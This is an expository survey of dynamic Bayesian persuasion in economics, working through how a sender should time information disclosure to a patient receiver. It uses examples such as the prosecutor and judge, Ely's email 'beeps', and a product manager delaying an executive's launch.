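# Optimal Information Disclosure over Time to a Patient Receiver

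## One-shot persuasion and a receiver who looks ahead

Bayesian persuasion is a part of game theory about influencing someone's choice by controlling what they learn. A sender decides what information to release, and a receiver updates its beliefs and acts. The sender cares which action the receiver takes, but it cannot pay for that action or make the decision for the receiver. In dynamic persuasion, the receiver chooses repeatedly, and the sender must decide what to tell it and when.

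The main application in Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov's *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (2020) is a drug company facing a regulator. The company wants its drug to stay on the market. It cannot pay the regulator to put off a recall, but it can choose which safety trials to run and when. A trial result may change what the regulator thinks of the drug. The prospect of a result next year may also get the regulator to wait until then, whatever it thinks of the drug now. Changing the receiver's beliefs can work even when the receiver makes only one decision, but promising later information works only if the receiver cares about the future. Such a promise also changes which beliefs are good enough for the sender.

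### The prosecutor and the judge

The one-decision version comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their example, a prosecutor (the sender) tries to get a judge (the receiver) to convict a defendant. The unknown state is whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and both sides start with a prior belief of 0.3 that he is guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, so she convicts when her belief in guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and by assumption she convicts.) The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whatever the truth.

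The prosecutor's only tool is a signal: an investigation whose result depends, perhaps with some randomness, on the state. With no investigation the judge stays at 0.3 and always acquits. With a perfect investigation she convicts exactly the guilty, 30% of defendants. The prosecutor's best choice lies between these. He designs an investigation with two possible results, call them $g$ and $i$. A guilty defendant always produces $g$. An innocent one produces $i$ with probability 4/7 and $g$ with probability 3/7. Bayes' rule, which divides the probability of "guilty and $g$" by the probability of $g$, then puts the judge's belief after $g$ at

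$$\Pr(\text{guilty} \mid g) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5 .$$

That is just enough for her to convict whenever she sees $g$. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor built the investigation to maximise convictions.

The prosecutor's strategy works without fooling the judge. She was going to acquit anyway, so he loses nothing by making her certain of innocence after $i$, and doing so raises her belief in guilt after $g$. If he let any more innocent defendants produce $g$, that belief would fall below 0.5 and he would lose every conviction.

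The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right 70% of the time. With the investigation, she is right in all of her acquittals (40% of cases) and half of her convictions (another 30%), which is also 70%. Learning the truth would be worth 0.3 more to her. In a single period, the prosecutor has no use for that 0.3 because there is no later action he could trade it for.

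### Averages and the concave envelope

The judge's belief after seeing the result is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, so its average is $0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, the prior. The average equals the prior for every signal. The belief after a given result, times the probability of that result, is the probability that the defendant is guilty and the result occurs. Summing over all results gives the prior probability of guilt. A sender can therefore spread beliefs out but cannot raise their average. Over several periods, the same fact makes the receiver's belief a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value.

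The converse is also true. Any collection of beliefs and probabilities that averages to the prior can be produced by some signal. Such a collection is usually called a splitting of the prior. Renault, Solan and Vieille, in *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision* (2018), credit this result to Aumann and Maschler's work on repeated games. It makes the problem tractable because the sender can choose a splitting without having to consider investigations.

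The prosecutor's payoff is 0 when the judge's belief $p$ is below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upward. Splitting the prior into two beliefs gives him an expected payoff equal to the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the two corresponding points on the payoff graph. His best payoff at any prior is therefore the greatest height such a line can reach there. These greatest heights form the concave envelope, the smallest concave function that nowhere falls below the original graph (Kamenica and Gentzkow call it the "concave closure"). In the example, the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at $p=0$ to 1 at $p=0.5$ and then stays flat. Its height on the sloping part is $2p$, which is 0.6 at the prior of 0.3. The investigation produces the beliefs at the two ends of the slope, 0 and 0.5.

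The sender gains from some signal if the concave envelope lies above the payoff graph at the prior. Disclosing nothing is optimal when the graph is concave, and full disclosure is optimal when it is convex.

All of this depends on commitment. The prosecutor picks the investigation before he knows how it will come out, the judge sees which one he picked, and he has to report the result as it is. If he could report $g$ whatever the result, $g$ would carry no information and the judge would go back to acquitting everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and list situations that come close to it. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals want clinical trials registered before the first patient enrols. They also prove that a sender without this power never gains more than one who has it, so a prosecutor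 who can't commit also wins convictions at most 60% of the time. When there are several periods, a sender may be able to commit only to the current signal (one-period commitment) or to its whole plan for the future (long-term commitment). The rest of this setup assumes long-term commitment.

### What compliance costs, and what can pay for it

Suppose the receiver now chooses an action in every period, forever, while the state stays the same. A myopic receiver, which cares only about the current period, still picks the best action given its current belief. The sender has to consider future periods because, as Renault and colleagues point out, it can't withhold tomorrow what it reveals today. But promising to reveal information tomorrow doesn't affect what a myopic receiver does today.

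The analysis changes when the receiver is patient, and the clearest account is Zhao, Mezzetti and colleagues' *Contracting over persistent information* (2024), whose notation is used here. There are two states, and $p$ is the receiver's belief that the state is the second one. The sender gets a positive payoff in each period in which the receiver takes one particular action, $a^*$, and nothing otherwise. The receiver's expected payoff in one period from action $a$ at belief $p$ is $u(a,p)$. Both players discount payoffs by a factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1 per period, and total payoffs are multiplied by $1-\delta$, so that getting $x$ in every period forever is worth $x$.

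Two functions do most of the work. The first, $m(p)$, is the most the receiver can expect in a period if it learns nothing more:

$$m(p) = \max_a u(a,p).$$

The second, $M(p)$, is what it expects if it will learn the state before choosing:

$$M(p) = (1-p)\,m(0) + p\,m(1).$$

The difference $M(p) - m(p)$ is the value of information. For the judge, $m(p)$ is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, and $M(p)$ is 1, so the value of information at the prior is the 0.3 she never received. This value is zero at $p=0$ and $p=1$, where she already knows the state.

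Now let the sender ask for $a^*$ and promise that, if the receiver obeys, its expected payoff from the next period onward will be $w$. Obeying is worth $(1-\delta)u(a^*,p) + \delta w$. If the receiver disobeys, the sender says nothing ever again. The receiver then takes its best action at belief $p$ today and in every later period, which is worth $m(p)$. So it complies exactly when

$$(1-\delta)\,u(a^*,p) + \delta w \;\ge\; m(p).$$

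Moving terms around makes the bargain easier to see:

$$\delta\,[\,w - m(p)\,] \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,[\,m(p) - u(a^*,p)\,].$$

The right side is the opportunity cost, which is what the receiver gives up this period by taking $a^*$ instead of its best action. The left side is what it gains later from the promised information. The promise $w$ cannot exceed $M(p)$, because no plan is better for the receiver than telling it everything from the next period on.

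Silence is the harshest punishment the sender can impose on a disobedient receiver. It holds the receiver's payoff to exactly $m(p)$, and no signal plan can push the payoff lower. The receiver knows the sender's plan, so it can always ignore a signal and keep playing its best action at its old belief, which secures $m(p)$. If it does use the signals, it does at least as well on average. Geometrically, $m$ is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, one per action, so it is convex, and spreading beliefs out around $p$ cannot lower the average of $m$.

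This is why the threat of silence appears in otherwise very different models. In Ball's *Dynamic Information Provision* (2023), where the state drifts continuously and the receiver picks a number instead of one of a few actions, the sender cuts off all information after a single disobedient act. *Learning to Design Information* (2026) uses the same punishment with a finite number of periods, and proves that a sender who can use it never does worse than one restricted to one-shot persuasion, and sometimes does strictly better. The threat works only if the sender can see what the receiver does. Ball notes that without such monitoring the receiver would act myopically. The receiver must also be unable to infer the state from its own payoffs, which is plausible for the judge, who may never find out whether the verdict was right, but less so for an investor.

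### Two kinds of threshold

With no promise on offer, the receiver takes $a^*$ only where $a^*$ is already its best action, that is, where $u(a^*,p) = m(p)$. The edge of this set of beliefs is the one-period threshold. With the largest possible promise, full disclosure in the next period, it takes $a^*$ wherever

$$(1-\delta)\,u(a^*,p) + \delta M(p) \;\ge\; m(p),$$

and the edge of this set is the promise threshold. Every belief that passes the first test passes the second, because $M(p)$ is never below $m(p)$.

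To see how far apart the two can be, suppose the judge rules every month on whether the same suspect stays in custody, with the payoffs from before. Her one-period threshold is 0.5. In exchange for learning the truth next month, she is willing to order custody now if $(1-\delta)p + \delta \ge 1-p$, which works out to

$$p \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

This threshold is 0.5 at $\delta = 0$, one third at $\delta = 0.5$, and about 0.09 at $\delta = 0.9$. At the prior of 0.3, a judge with a discount factor of 4/7 or more would accept the deal, even though she thinks the suspect is probably innocent. The prosecutor should not necessarily offer it, because a lower threshold gets him custody this month, but the truth he reveals in return frees the innocent next month. Zhao and colleagues prove that with only two actions, the one-shot signal remains optimal.

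The promise matters a great deal in the paper's leading example, which has three actions. Action $a_0$ pays the receiver 1 in the first state and nothing in the second. Action $a_1$ pays 2 in the second state and nothing in the first. The sender's favourite, $a^*$, pays ½ in both. The receiver could be a firm able to commit to either of two products, and the sender a consultant who wants it to continue a modest pilot project instead. Here $m(p)$ is the larger of $1-p$ and $2p$, which never falls below 2/3, so $a^*$ is not the receiver's best action at any belief. There is therefore no one-period threshold to reach, and one-shot persuasion earns the sender nothing.

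Promises get around this. With $\delta = ½$ the two weights in the compliance condition are equal, and the receiver accepts full disclosure next period as payment whenever the value of information is at least the opportunity cost:

| Belief $p$ | $m(p)$ | $M(p)$ | Value of information | Opportunity cost of $a^*$ | Takes $a^*$ for full disclosure next period? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9/10 | 11/10 | 1/5 | 2/5 | No |
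| 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 | Yes |
| 3/5 | 6/5 | 8/5 | 2/5 | 7/10 | No |

The receiver complies at all beliefs from 1/6 to 1/2. Outside that range, it is so sure of the state that learning the truth would add little to its payoff, and choosing $a^*$ would mean giving up too much from its best action. The promise threshold therefore has two sides here, and the receiver can stop complying if the sender makes it too confident in either direction. A more patient receiver complies over a wider range, from about 0.03 to 0.86 at $\delta = 0.9$.

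The middle row also gives a hint about the best plan. At a belief of 1/3, the condition holds with equality when $w = 5/6$, which is 1/6 more than the receiver would get with no information. Full disclosure gives the receiver 2/3 more than no information, so a consultant who disclosed everything after one period of compliance would be giving four times the gain needed to secure it.

### An odd kind of payment

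Ball frames the general problem as using information in place of money, and most of the difficulty comes from how the two differ. An employer who pays a wage this month can stop paying next month, and this month's wage does not make next month's worth any less to the worker. But a sender who reveals a fixed state cannot take the knowledge back and has no information left to offer as a reward. Ball compares the situation with models of apprenticeship, in which the apprentice can leave at any time with whatever the master has taught so far.

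Because $M$ is linear in $p$ and beliefs average to the prior, no signal changes the expected value of $M$. A signal that raises the receiver's expected $m$ must therefore lower the expected remaining value of information, $M(p) - m(p)$, by the same amount. While the state stays fixed, the initial value of $M(p) - m(p)$ limits the total expected benefit the sender can give the receiver. The prosecutor's one-shot signal gives the judge no benefit, so on average it leaves the remaining value of information unchanged. If the state keeps changing, old information becomes outdated and the remaining value rises again, which is why Ball's sender keeps its leverage even over a receiver that knows the current state.

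Rewarding the receiver with information also changes how much reward it needs to comply next time. In the three-action example, when a signal moves the receiver's belief from 1/3 to 1/2, the payoff it gives up by taking $a^*$ rises from 1/6 to 1/2. A signal that moves the belief the other way may reduce this loss relative to the value of the information the sender has left to offer. The sender therefore has to consider the belief each reward produces, and it cannot always move that belief in the direction it prefers, because the receiver's beliefs after the signal must average to its belief before it. Withholding information, unlike withholding money, also leads the receiver to make worse decisions in the meantime. If the sender also wants those decisions to fit the state, as in Ball's model, it bears part of that loss.

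The literature contains three answers to how a sender should release its information over time. The first is to send the one-shot signal at the start and nothing afterwards. Liu, in *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards* (2021), finds this optimal when the sender is at least as patient as the receiver and the passage of time alone reveals nothing about the task. The second is to stay silent and then reveal everything at once, which is best for the drug company in Orlov and colleagues' model if it can commit to future trials. The third is to reveal the state gradually, in exchange for more compliance at each step, as the sender in Zhao and colleagues' model generally does when the receiver has more than two actions. The best plan depends on how many actions the receiver has and whether it can reverse them, which player is more patient, whether the state stays fixed, how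 far ahead the sender can commit, what the information is worth to the receiver and whether the receiver can get it elsewhere, and how much the sender knows and can compute when it draws up the plan.

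## When the one-shot policy remains optimal

A sender who faces a myopic receiver and a fixed state gains nothing from a longer horizon. Under any plan, the receiver's belief in each period averages to the prior, so the sender's expected payoff in that period cannot exceed the concave envelope at the prior, which is the one-shot value. Sending the one-shot signal at the start and then staying silent achieves this value in every period, so no plan can beat it, whatever the sender's discount factor. If the judge reviews custody every month and thinks only about the current month, the prosecutor runs his investigation once and 60% of suspects stay in custody permanently.

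Ashkenazi-Golan, Hernández and colleagues (2023), in *Markovian persuasion with two states*, point to the same pattern in Aumann and Maschler's repeated games, where the informed player reveals something in the first period and nothing afterwards. The argument requires a sender who knows everything at the outset. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Persuading while Learning*, study a sender who learns the state gradually while trying to get a customer to adopt a product, and so can't put all its information into the first message.

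### Greedy disclosure when the state moves

Sending one signal and then staying silent stops working once the state can change, because the receiver's belief drifts. Renault, Solan and Vieille study a sender who advises an investor and collects a fee each time the investor invests. The investor is myopic and invests whenever the expected return is not negative. The state follows a Markov chain, a random process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. If the investor hears nothing, their belief drifts towards the long-run share of time the chain spends in each state.

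Disclosing information about today's state may earn the sender today's fee, but it also reduces the sender's informational advantage tomorrow, because today's state helps predict tomorrow's. Under the greedy policy, the sender maximises the chance of investment in each period and reveals as little as it can while doing so. If the investor is already willing to invest, the sender discloses nothing. Renault and colleagues note that a sender can follow this policy without knowing the transition probabilities or even its own discount factor.

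They prove that with two states the greedy policy is optimal from any starting belief. The prosecutor's numbers show why in the main case. Let the investor's threshold be 0.5 and the long-run belief 0.3, and suppose that in each period the belief closes half of its distance to 0.3. Starting at 0.3, the greedy signal moves the belief to 0 with probability 0.4 and to 0.5 with probability 0.6. By the next period these beliefs have drifted to 0.15 and 0.4. The greedy signal then produces investment with probability 0.3 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, and the average is

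$$0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.6 .$$

The sender loses nothing by disclosing early. The average belief in each period depends only on the prior and the chain, whatever the signals, so the one-period value at that average is an upper bound on the period's payoff. Below the threshold, the one-period value is linear in the belief, so spreading beliefs out within that region doesn't change the average payoff. When the long-run belief lies below the threshold and the state is persistent, beliefs never drift above the threshold. The greedy policy therefore attains the upper bound in every period.

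If the long-run belief is instead above the threshold and the state is persistent, then once an investor starts investing, their belief drifts further into the region where investing is best, and they need no more messages. For this case and for those where good periods tend to follow bad ones, Renault and colleagues show that the greedy policy's payoff is concave in the belief. With two states, this concavity rules out any improvement.

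### The three-state counterexample

With three states the policy can fail badly. In Renault and colleagues' counterexample, one state is good for the investor and two are bad, one much milder than the other. To illustrate with numbers, suppose the investor is willing to invest at a 1% chance of the good state if the alternative is the mild state, but requires a 50% chance if the alternative is the severe one. The prior is 2% good and 98% severe. In each period the state turns mild with probability one-half, and once mild it stays mild.

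A greedy sender immediately tells the investor "severe" with probability 0.96 and otherwise leaves the investor with a fifty-fifty belief, which is just enough for investment. After hearing "severe", the investor knows that the good state can no longer occur and never invests again. The sender's total payoff is therefore at most 0.04.

If the sender instead waits one period, the belief drifts to 1% good, 50% mild and 49% severe. The sender can then separate the two bad states so that, with probability about 0.505, the investor's belief becomes 1% good and 99% mild, and the investor invests. With a discount factor of ½, that second period alone is worth about 0.126, three times what the greedy policy can earn in total. The greedy policy does worse because it uses the small probability of the good state to offset the severe state, before the sender has the chance to use it to offset the mild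 one.

This is a fairly extreme case, as the authors acknowledge, although it still holds under small changes to the chain. In the same example, the optimal plan sometimes differs from the greedy signal even when it discloses something, so adding a waiting period to the greedy policy does not always make it optimal.

In chains where the state stays the same until a random shock and is then redrawn from a fixed distribution, greedy disclosure is optimal for any number of states if the prior equals the long-run belief. From any other prior, some optimal plan becomes greedy after a finite time, so any failure of greedy disclosure is temporary and due mostly to an unusual prior.

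### Beeps

*Beeps* (Ely, 2017) gives the best-known example of a moving state. A worker (the receiver) stops to check her email once she thinks an unread message is likely enough. The sender sees the inbox, wants her to keep working, and can commit in advance to any rule for when the computer beeps.

Let emails arrive at random, on average one an hour, and let the worker check when her belief that one is waiting goes above one half. With no beeps at all, her belief reaches one half after about 42 minutes. The formulas in Ely's online appendix to *Beeps* (2016) give the following comparison:

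| Rule | Expected minutes of work before she checks |
|---|---|
| Never beep | 42 |
| Beep as soon as an email arrives | 60 |
| Beep at once for a random 80% of emails | 70 |
| Beep 42 minutes after the first email arrives | 102 |

The delayed beep is optimal. For the first 42 minutes it can't sound, and the worker's belief climbs to one half. From then on, she learns from silence only that the inbox was empty 42 minutes ago. She knew the same at the 42-minute mark, so her belief stays at one half and she keeps working. When the beep comes, she is certain and stops. The sender is again following the greedy policy, staying silent until her belief reaches the threshold and then repeatedly splitting it between the threshold and certainty.

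The worker in this example is myopic. Zhao and colleagues describe the published model as one long-lived sender facing a sequence of short-lived receivers. Ely extends it to several receivers at once, and his appendix adds more states and actions but not a patient receiver. Zhao and colleagues report that his 2015 working paper considers a long-lived receiver and reformulates the problem recursively, with the promised payoff as an extra variable. This reformulation does not solve the problem, so the delayed beep is not known to be the best rule for a worker who would put off checking now to get a more useful beep later.

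### More than two actions

Even with a myopic receiver and only two states, the greedy policy can fail to be optimal if the receiver has more than two actions. In an example from Ely's appendix, the sender gets 5/4 while the worker is certain that her inbox is empty and can concentrate fully, 1 while she has some doubt but keeps working, and 0 once her belief that it is not empty passes one half. Under the greedy policy, the sender would split any belief below one half between 0 and one half. Under the optimal policy, the sender first uses messages that either keep her certain or move her belief to a positive level below one half, then stays silent while that belief rises to one half, and only then uses delayed beeps.

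Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues model the sender as a wine seller whose buyers order more cases the better they think the wine is. Each extra case is worth less to the seller than the last, so the seller's payoff is a step function of the buyers' belief, with smaller steps towards the top. Wine quality switches between two states. In the limit as periods become very short, the optimal policy is greedy when the belief is below its long-run level, but generally not when it is above. Between two neighbouring steps there is a cutoff below which the seller stays silent and above which the seller splits the belief between the cutoff and the next step up.

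This holds for two reasons. The seller can move a belief from one point to another by saying nothing and letting it drift, or by repeated splitting, in which the belief drifts slightly and the seller immediately splits it between the two points. Repeated splitting gets the belief there sooner, once discounting is taken into account, and the seller earns more along the way because the belief spends part of the time on the higher step.

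Below the long-run belief, beliefs drift towards ones the seller likes, so both considerations favour splitting. Above it, they drift towards ones the seller likes less, and the seller would rather go slowly. If the belief is just above a step, splitting gives only a small chance of reaching the next one, so silence is better. That chance grows as the belief rises, and just below the next step it is large enough that splitting is better. In the two-action case, the staircase has only one step and the result reduces to the greedy policy of Ely and of Renault and colleagues.

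### What patience is worth to the sender

The results so far describe the sender's best policy. Shaiderman (2025), in *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, asks how much the sender earns from it as its discount factor changes, for any finite number of states and still with a myopic receiver. If the prior is a long-run belief of the chain, the sender's best average payoff never rises as it becomes more patient. At a discount factor of zero this payoff is the one-shot value, so the one-shot value is a ceiling for every more patient sender. (The ceiling alone follows from the averaging argument at the start of this section. The new part is that the payoff cannot go down and then up again as the discount factor rises.)

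Shaiderman's proof uses an imaginary game in which the receiver loses all memory with a fixed probability each period. Each memory loss returns the belief to its long-run level and restarts the game. The random time between losses has the same effect as discounting, and more frequent losses correspond to a less patient sender.

The starting belief matters here too. In the three-state counterexample, which starts far from the long-run belief, the sender's payoff rises from 0.04 when the discount factor $\delta$ is 0 to at least 0.126 when it is ½. But if the chain's long-run distribution doesn't depend on its initial state, the payoff converges to the same limit from every prior as $\delta$ approaches 1. Shaiderman shows that the gap between the payoff and this limit shrinks at least almost as fast as $1-\delta$.

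### A patient receiver with two actions

None of this tests how well promises work, because promises require a patient receiver. Zhao and colleagues' two-action theorem covers a patient receiver when the state is fixed, and its proof uses averages over time.

Call the receiver's two actions $a^*$, which the sender wants, and $b$. Take any plan and the receiver's best response to it. Let $s$ be the discounted share of time in which the receiver takes $a^*$, so that a period $t$ counts with weight $(1-\delta)\delta^{t-1}$. Let $x$ be the receiver's average belief over those periods, with the same weights, and $y$ its average belief over the periods in which it takes $b$. Beliefs average to the prior $p_0$ in every period, so

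$$s\,x + (1-s)\,y = p_0 .$$

Expected payoffs are linear in the belief, so the receiver's total payoff depends only on these averages. It must be at least $m(p_0)$, which the receiver can secure by ignoring the sender:

$$s\,u(a^*,x) + (1-s)\,u(b,y) \;\ge\; m(p_0).$$

Suppose $a^*$ were worse than $b$ at the average belief $x$. Replacing $u(a^*,x)$ by $u(b,x)$ would then make the left side strictly larger. But after the replacement, the left side is the payoff from taking $b$ forever, $u(b,p_0)$, which is at most $m(p_0)$. The original left side would therefore be below $m(p_0)$, a contradiction. So $a^*$ is a best action at $x$, and by the same reasoning $b$ is a best action at $y$.

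The sender can therefore use a one-shot signal that produces belief $x$ with probability $s$ and belief $y$ with probability $1-s$, then say nothing more. The receiver willingly takes $a^*$ forever at belief $x$ and $b$ forever at belief $y$. The sender's payoff is the same as under the original plan because it is also linear in the belief. So for every dynamic plan, there is a one-shot plan that gives the sender the same payoff.

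The custody example makes this less abstract. A judge with a discount factor of 4/7 and a belief of 0.3 is just willing to order custody this month in return for the truth next month. The first month carries a weight of 3/7 and the rest 4/7, so the discounted share of time in custody is

$$\tfrac{3}{7} + \tfrac{4}{7}\times 0.3 = 0.6 ,$$

the same 60% the prosecutor gets from the one-shot signal. Her average belief over the time in custody is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, which is her one-period threshold. She orders custody at a belief of 0.3 in the first month and at certainty later on, and the two average out to the belief that the one-shot investigation would have given her directly.

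More patience doesn't help the prosecutor. At a discount factor of 0.9, the judge would accept five months of custody followed by the truth, but not six. Five months gives the prosecutor about 0.587, slightly less than the 0.6 he gets from the one-shot policy, because he has to stop at a whole number of months. For every month of custody he gains by promising the truth, he loses at least as much later.

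The proof fails with a third action because a receiver who has stopped taking $a^*$ may choose one alternative when it learns that the state is the first and another when it learns that the state is the second. Its average payoff over those periods can exceed what any single action would yield at the average belief, so the replacement step no longer leads to a contradiction. The sender can offer this extra payoff in return for compliance, which is why gradual disclosure beats the one-shot signal in the three-action example.

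### When quitting is final

Zhao and colleagues' theorem assumes that the state is fixed, that both players have the same discount factor, and that the receiver makes a new choice each period with the same payoffs available. The proof explicitly uses the first two assumptions. If the state changed over time, the average belief would change from period to period. If the discount factors differed, the share of time that matters to the sender would differ from the share that enters the receiver's calculation.

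The averaging argument doesn't require that the receiver be able to change his mind. Suppose $b$ means quitting for good. The one-shot plan never requires the receiver to come back after quitting, and he can still choose to quit at once or never quit, so the argument still holds. In Liu's model, a postdoc works on a project whose quality only the head of the laboratory knows. The head wants him to continue, and he can't return once he stops. Liu proves that the one-shot policy is optimal in this setting when the head is at least as patient as the postdoc and good and bad projects take equally long on average.

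The result can fail when the payoff from continuing changes over time. If good projects in Liu's model tend to finish sooner, each month without success makes the postdoc more pessimistic. After the best one-shot signal, he starts work but plans to quit at some date, even if the project is good. However patient the head is, she can do better by promising to reveal the project's quality when he is about to quit. He then carries on if the project is good, and he would have quit anyway if it is bad. If good projects tend to take longer, lack of success makes him more optimistic, and the one-shot signal remains optimal unless the head is less patient than he is.

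Other quitting games differ from the theorem's setting in similar ways. In Ely and Szydlowski's model, which Zhao and colleagues compare with their own, the hidden state is the number of periods of work a project needs. As the receiver works, less remains to be done, so a receiver who would have refused a hard project at the start may be willing to finish it later. In Orlov and colleagues' model, the receiver decides when to take an irreversible action whose payoff also depends on a public variable that fluctuates at random. This model builds on standard models of investment timing, in which a decision-maker may have reason to wait even if it will receive no information from anyone. Both models have a fixed hidden state and only two choices, to continue or to stop, yet the same belief can justify different choices at different dates.

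*Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) studies more general stopping problems, in which the receiver chooses both when to stop and what to do then. It shows that a sender with long-term commitment can reduce its problem to choosing a joint distribution of stopping times and beliefs. In the two-action repeated game, only the share of time each action is taken and the average beliefs matter, not the dates. When payoffs depend on the date, the sender must also choose the timing.

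## Staying silent and then revealing everything

In Orlov and colleagues' model, a sender who can commit does best to say nothing and then reveal everything, because the receiver will wait longer for the whole truth than for any partial report. The remaining question is how late the disclosure can come. Both players discount the future at the same rate, so the delay doesn't come from a difference in patience.

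### An option to launch

Besides drug recalls, the model describes an executive (the receiver) who decides when to launch a new product and can't undo the launch. The size of the market, $X$, is public and fluctuates at random. The product's quality, $\theta$, is fixed, and at first nobody knows it. A product manager (the sender) can run tests that reveal as much or as little about quality as he likes, but he has to publish the results. Launching brings each of them $\theta X$ minus a launch cost. The manager's cost is higher than the executive's, so he wants her to launch later, when the market is bigger.

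With no news to expect from the manager, the executive waits only for the market to grow. If her launch cost is $I$ and her belief that the product is good is $p$, she launches when the market reaches

$$x(p) = \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\cdot\frac{I}{\mathbb{E}_p[\theta]} .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_p[\theta]$ is the quality she expects, and $\beta > 1$ depends on the discount rate and the trend and volatility of the market. The higher the quality she expects, the sooner she launches. The manager's preferred launch point has the same form, with his cost in place of hers.

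From here on, suppose a good product has quality 1 and a bad one quality 0, and the launch costs her 1 and him 2. Suppose also that $\beta = 2$, which holds if the market has no trend and the yearly variance of its growth equals the discount rate. If she knew the product was good, she would launch it when the market reached size 2, but he would want her to wait until it reached 4. Neither ever wants to launch a bad product.

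### The longest delay she accepts

With $\beta = 2$, a payment of 1 that falls due when the market first reaches $z$ is worth $(x/z)^2$ today, where $x$ is today's market size. Suppose the manager promises to reveal the quality at $z$. If the product turns out to be good she launches it then, for a profit of $z-1$, so waiting for the test is worth

$$\left(\frac{x}{z}\right)^2 p\,(z-1).$$

With no promise she launches at $2/p$, where her expected profit is 1. That prospect is worth $(px/2)^2$ today. She accepts the promise if waiting is worth at least as much, and the market size $x$ drops out of the comparison:

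$$\frac{p\,(z-1)}{z^2} \;\ge\; \frac{p^2}{4}.$$

The largest $z$ that satisfies this is

$$\bar z(p) = \frac{2\left(1+\sqrt{1-p}\right)}{p}.$$

| Belief that the product is good | Market size at which she launches with no promise | Latest test she will wait for | Test the manager would promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | none |
| 8/9 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |
| 3/4 | 2.67 | 4 | 4 |
| 5/9 | 3.6 | 6 | 4 |

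At a belief of 8/9, the promise delays the launch of a good product from 2.25 to 3 and prevents the launch of a bad one. When she is already certain, the promise has no effect because she has nothing left to learn. In the last row, she would wait until 6, but the manager himself wants a good product on the market at 4.

She could also accept the promise and then launch early anyway. If the manager has set the latest acceptable date, waiting is worth $(px/2)^2$ at every market size along the way, and launching on the spot is worth $px-1$. The gap between them is

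$$\left(\frac{px}{2}\right)^2 - (px-1) = \left(\frac{px}{2}-1\right)^2,$$

which is never negative and is zero only at $x = 2/p$. So the one point at which she is tempted is the point where she would have launched without the promise. Once the market has grown past it, the test is close enough that she strictly prefers to wait.

Staying silent and then revealing everything is the manager's best plan if the market starts below the receiver's own launch point. Full disclosure prevents the launch of bad products, which neither of them wants, and the manager captures the resulting gain by delaying her launch. For example, suppose the belief is 8/9 and the market is at 2.25, where she is about to launch. If he says nothing, his expected payoff is 0 and hers is 1. If he promises a test when the market reaches 3, his rises to 0.5 and hers stays at 1.

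### Would the manager keep the promise?

When the market reaches 3, launching a good product at once is worth 1 to the manager. Waiting to launch it at 4 is worth $(3/4)^2 \times 2 = 1.125$, so he would rather put off the test, and the executive can work this out in advance.

Orlov and colleagues use a two-period version of the game to show that a promise of later information can fail completely. Suppose the sender never wants the receiver to act. In the last period he has no future to consider, so, like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, he runs an investigation that leaves the receiver no better off than silence would. In the first period she therefore expects nothing useful from him later, and she acts whenever she would have acted without a sender.

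The launch game is different because the two players partly agree. Once the market reaches 4, the manager wants a good product launched as much as she does, so he runs a full test even if nothing binds him to it. This test is the only thing he can credibly promise, and the table shows that she is willing to wait for it at any belief up to 3/4. In that range, commitment doesn't help him, because he can get the launch date he wants by staying silent until then.

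The executive gains too. At a belief of 0.6 she would take a test at any point up to about 5.4, and she gets one at 4, which makes the game worth 25% more to her than silence. (She may still have regrets. If the test shows that the product is good, she will wish that she had launched at 2, and Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2016), in *Persuading the Regular to Wait*, an earlier version of the paper, point out that the receiver sometimes does wait too long.)

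At beliefs above 3/4, she won't wait until 4 and he can't credibly offer anything sooner. He then does what the paper calls pipetting, after the laboratory tool that releases liquid a drop at a time. Start again from a belief of 8/9:

1. The manager stays silent until the market reaches 2.25 and she is about to launch.
2. He runs a test that has a small chance of proving the product good. If it does, she launches. If it doesn't, her belief slips a little, and she is now just willing to wait.
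3. Whenever the market climbs to a new high, he runs another such test, so that her belief slides down along her own launch threshold.
4. If the market gets to 2.67 with no proof, her belief is down to 3/4. He then goes quiet until 4 and reveals everything.

The expected value of a later belief equals the current belief, so the chance that one of these small tests proves the product good before the market gets to 2.67 is 5/9, provided that the market does get there. Starting from 2.25, the procedure is worth about 0.40 to the manager, compared with 0.50 under commitment and 0 under silence. The executive gains nothing extra, because each small test comes when she is indifferent between launching and waiting, and launching is still one of her best actions whatever the result.

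This equilibrium is essentially the only one in which both players' choices depend just on the current market size and belief. Oddly, at a belief of 0.8 she launches if the market is at 2.6 but waits if it is at 2.8. She waits at 2.8 because the manager is about to run a test that will either prove the product good or lower her belief to 3/4, where she strictly prefers to wait for full disclosure. The test is worth a brief wait because it can change her decision, whereas at 2.6 it can't change what she does.

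Whether the bias counts as small depends on more than the two launch costs. If the launch cost the manager 4, he would want to wait until the market reached 8, and she would agree to that only at beliefs up to 7/16. If it cost him 1.25, she would agree to his preferred wait at beliefs up to 0.96. Orlov and colleagues prove that this range of beliefs also widens when good and bad products differ more. If bad products are worthless, it also widens with the market's volatility, because a more volatile market reaches the test sooner.

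The result also holds if the manager knows the quality from the start, as long as the executive learns only from the test results and infers nothing from his choice of test.

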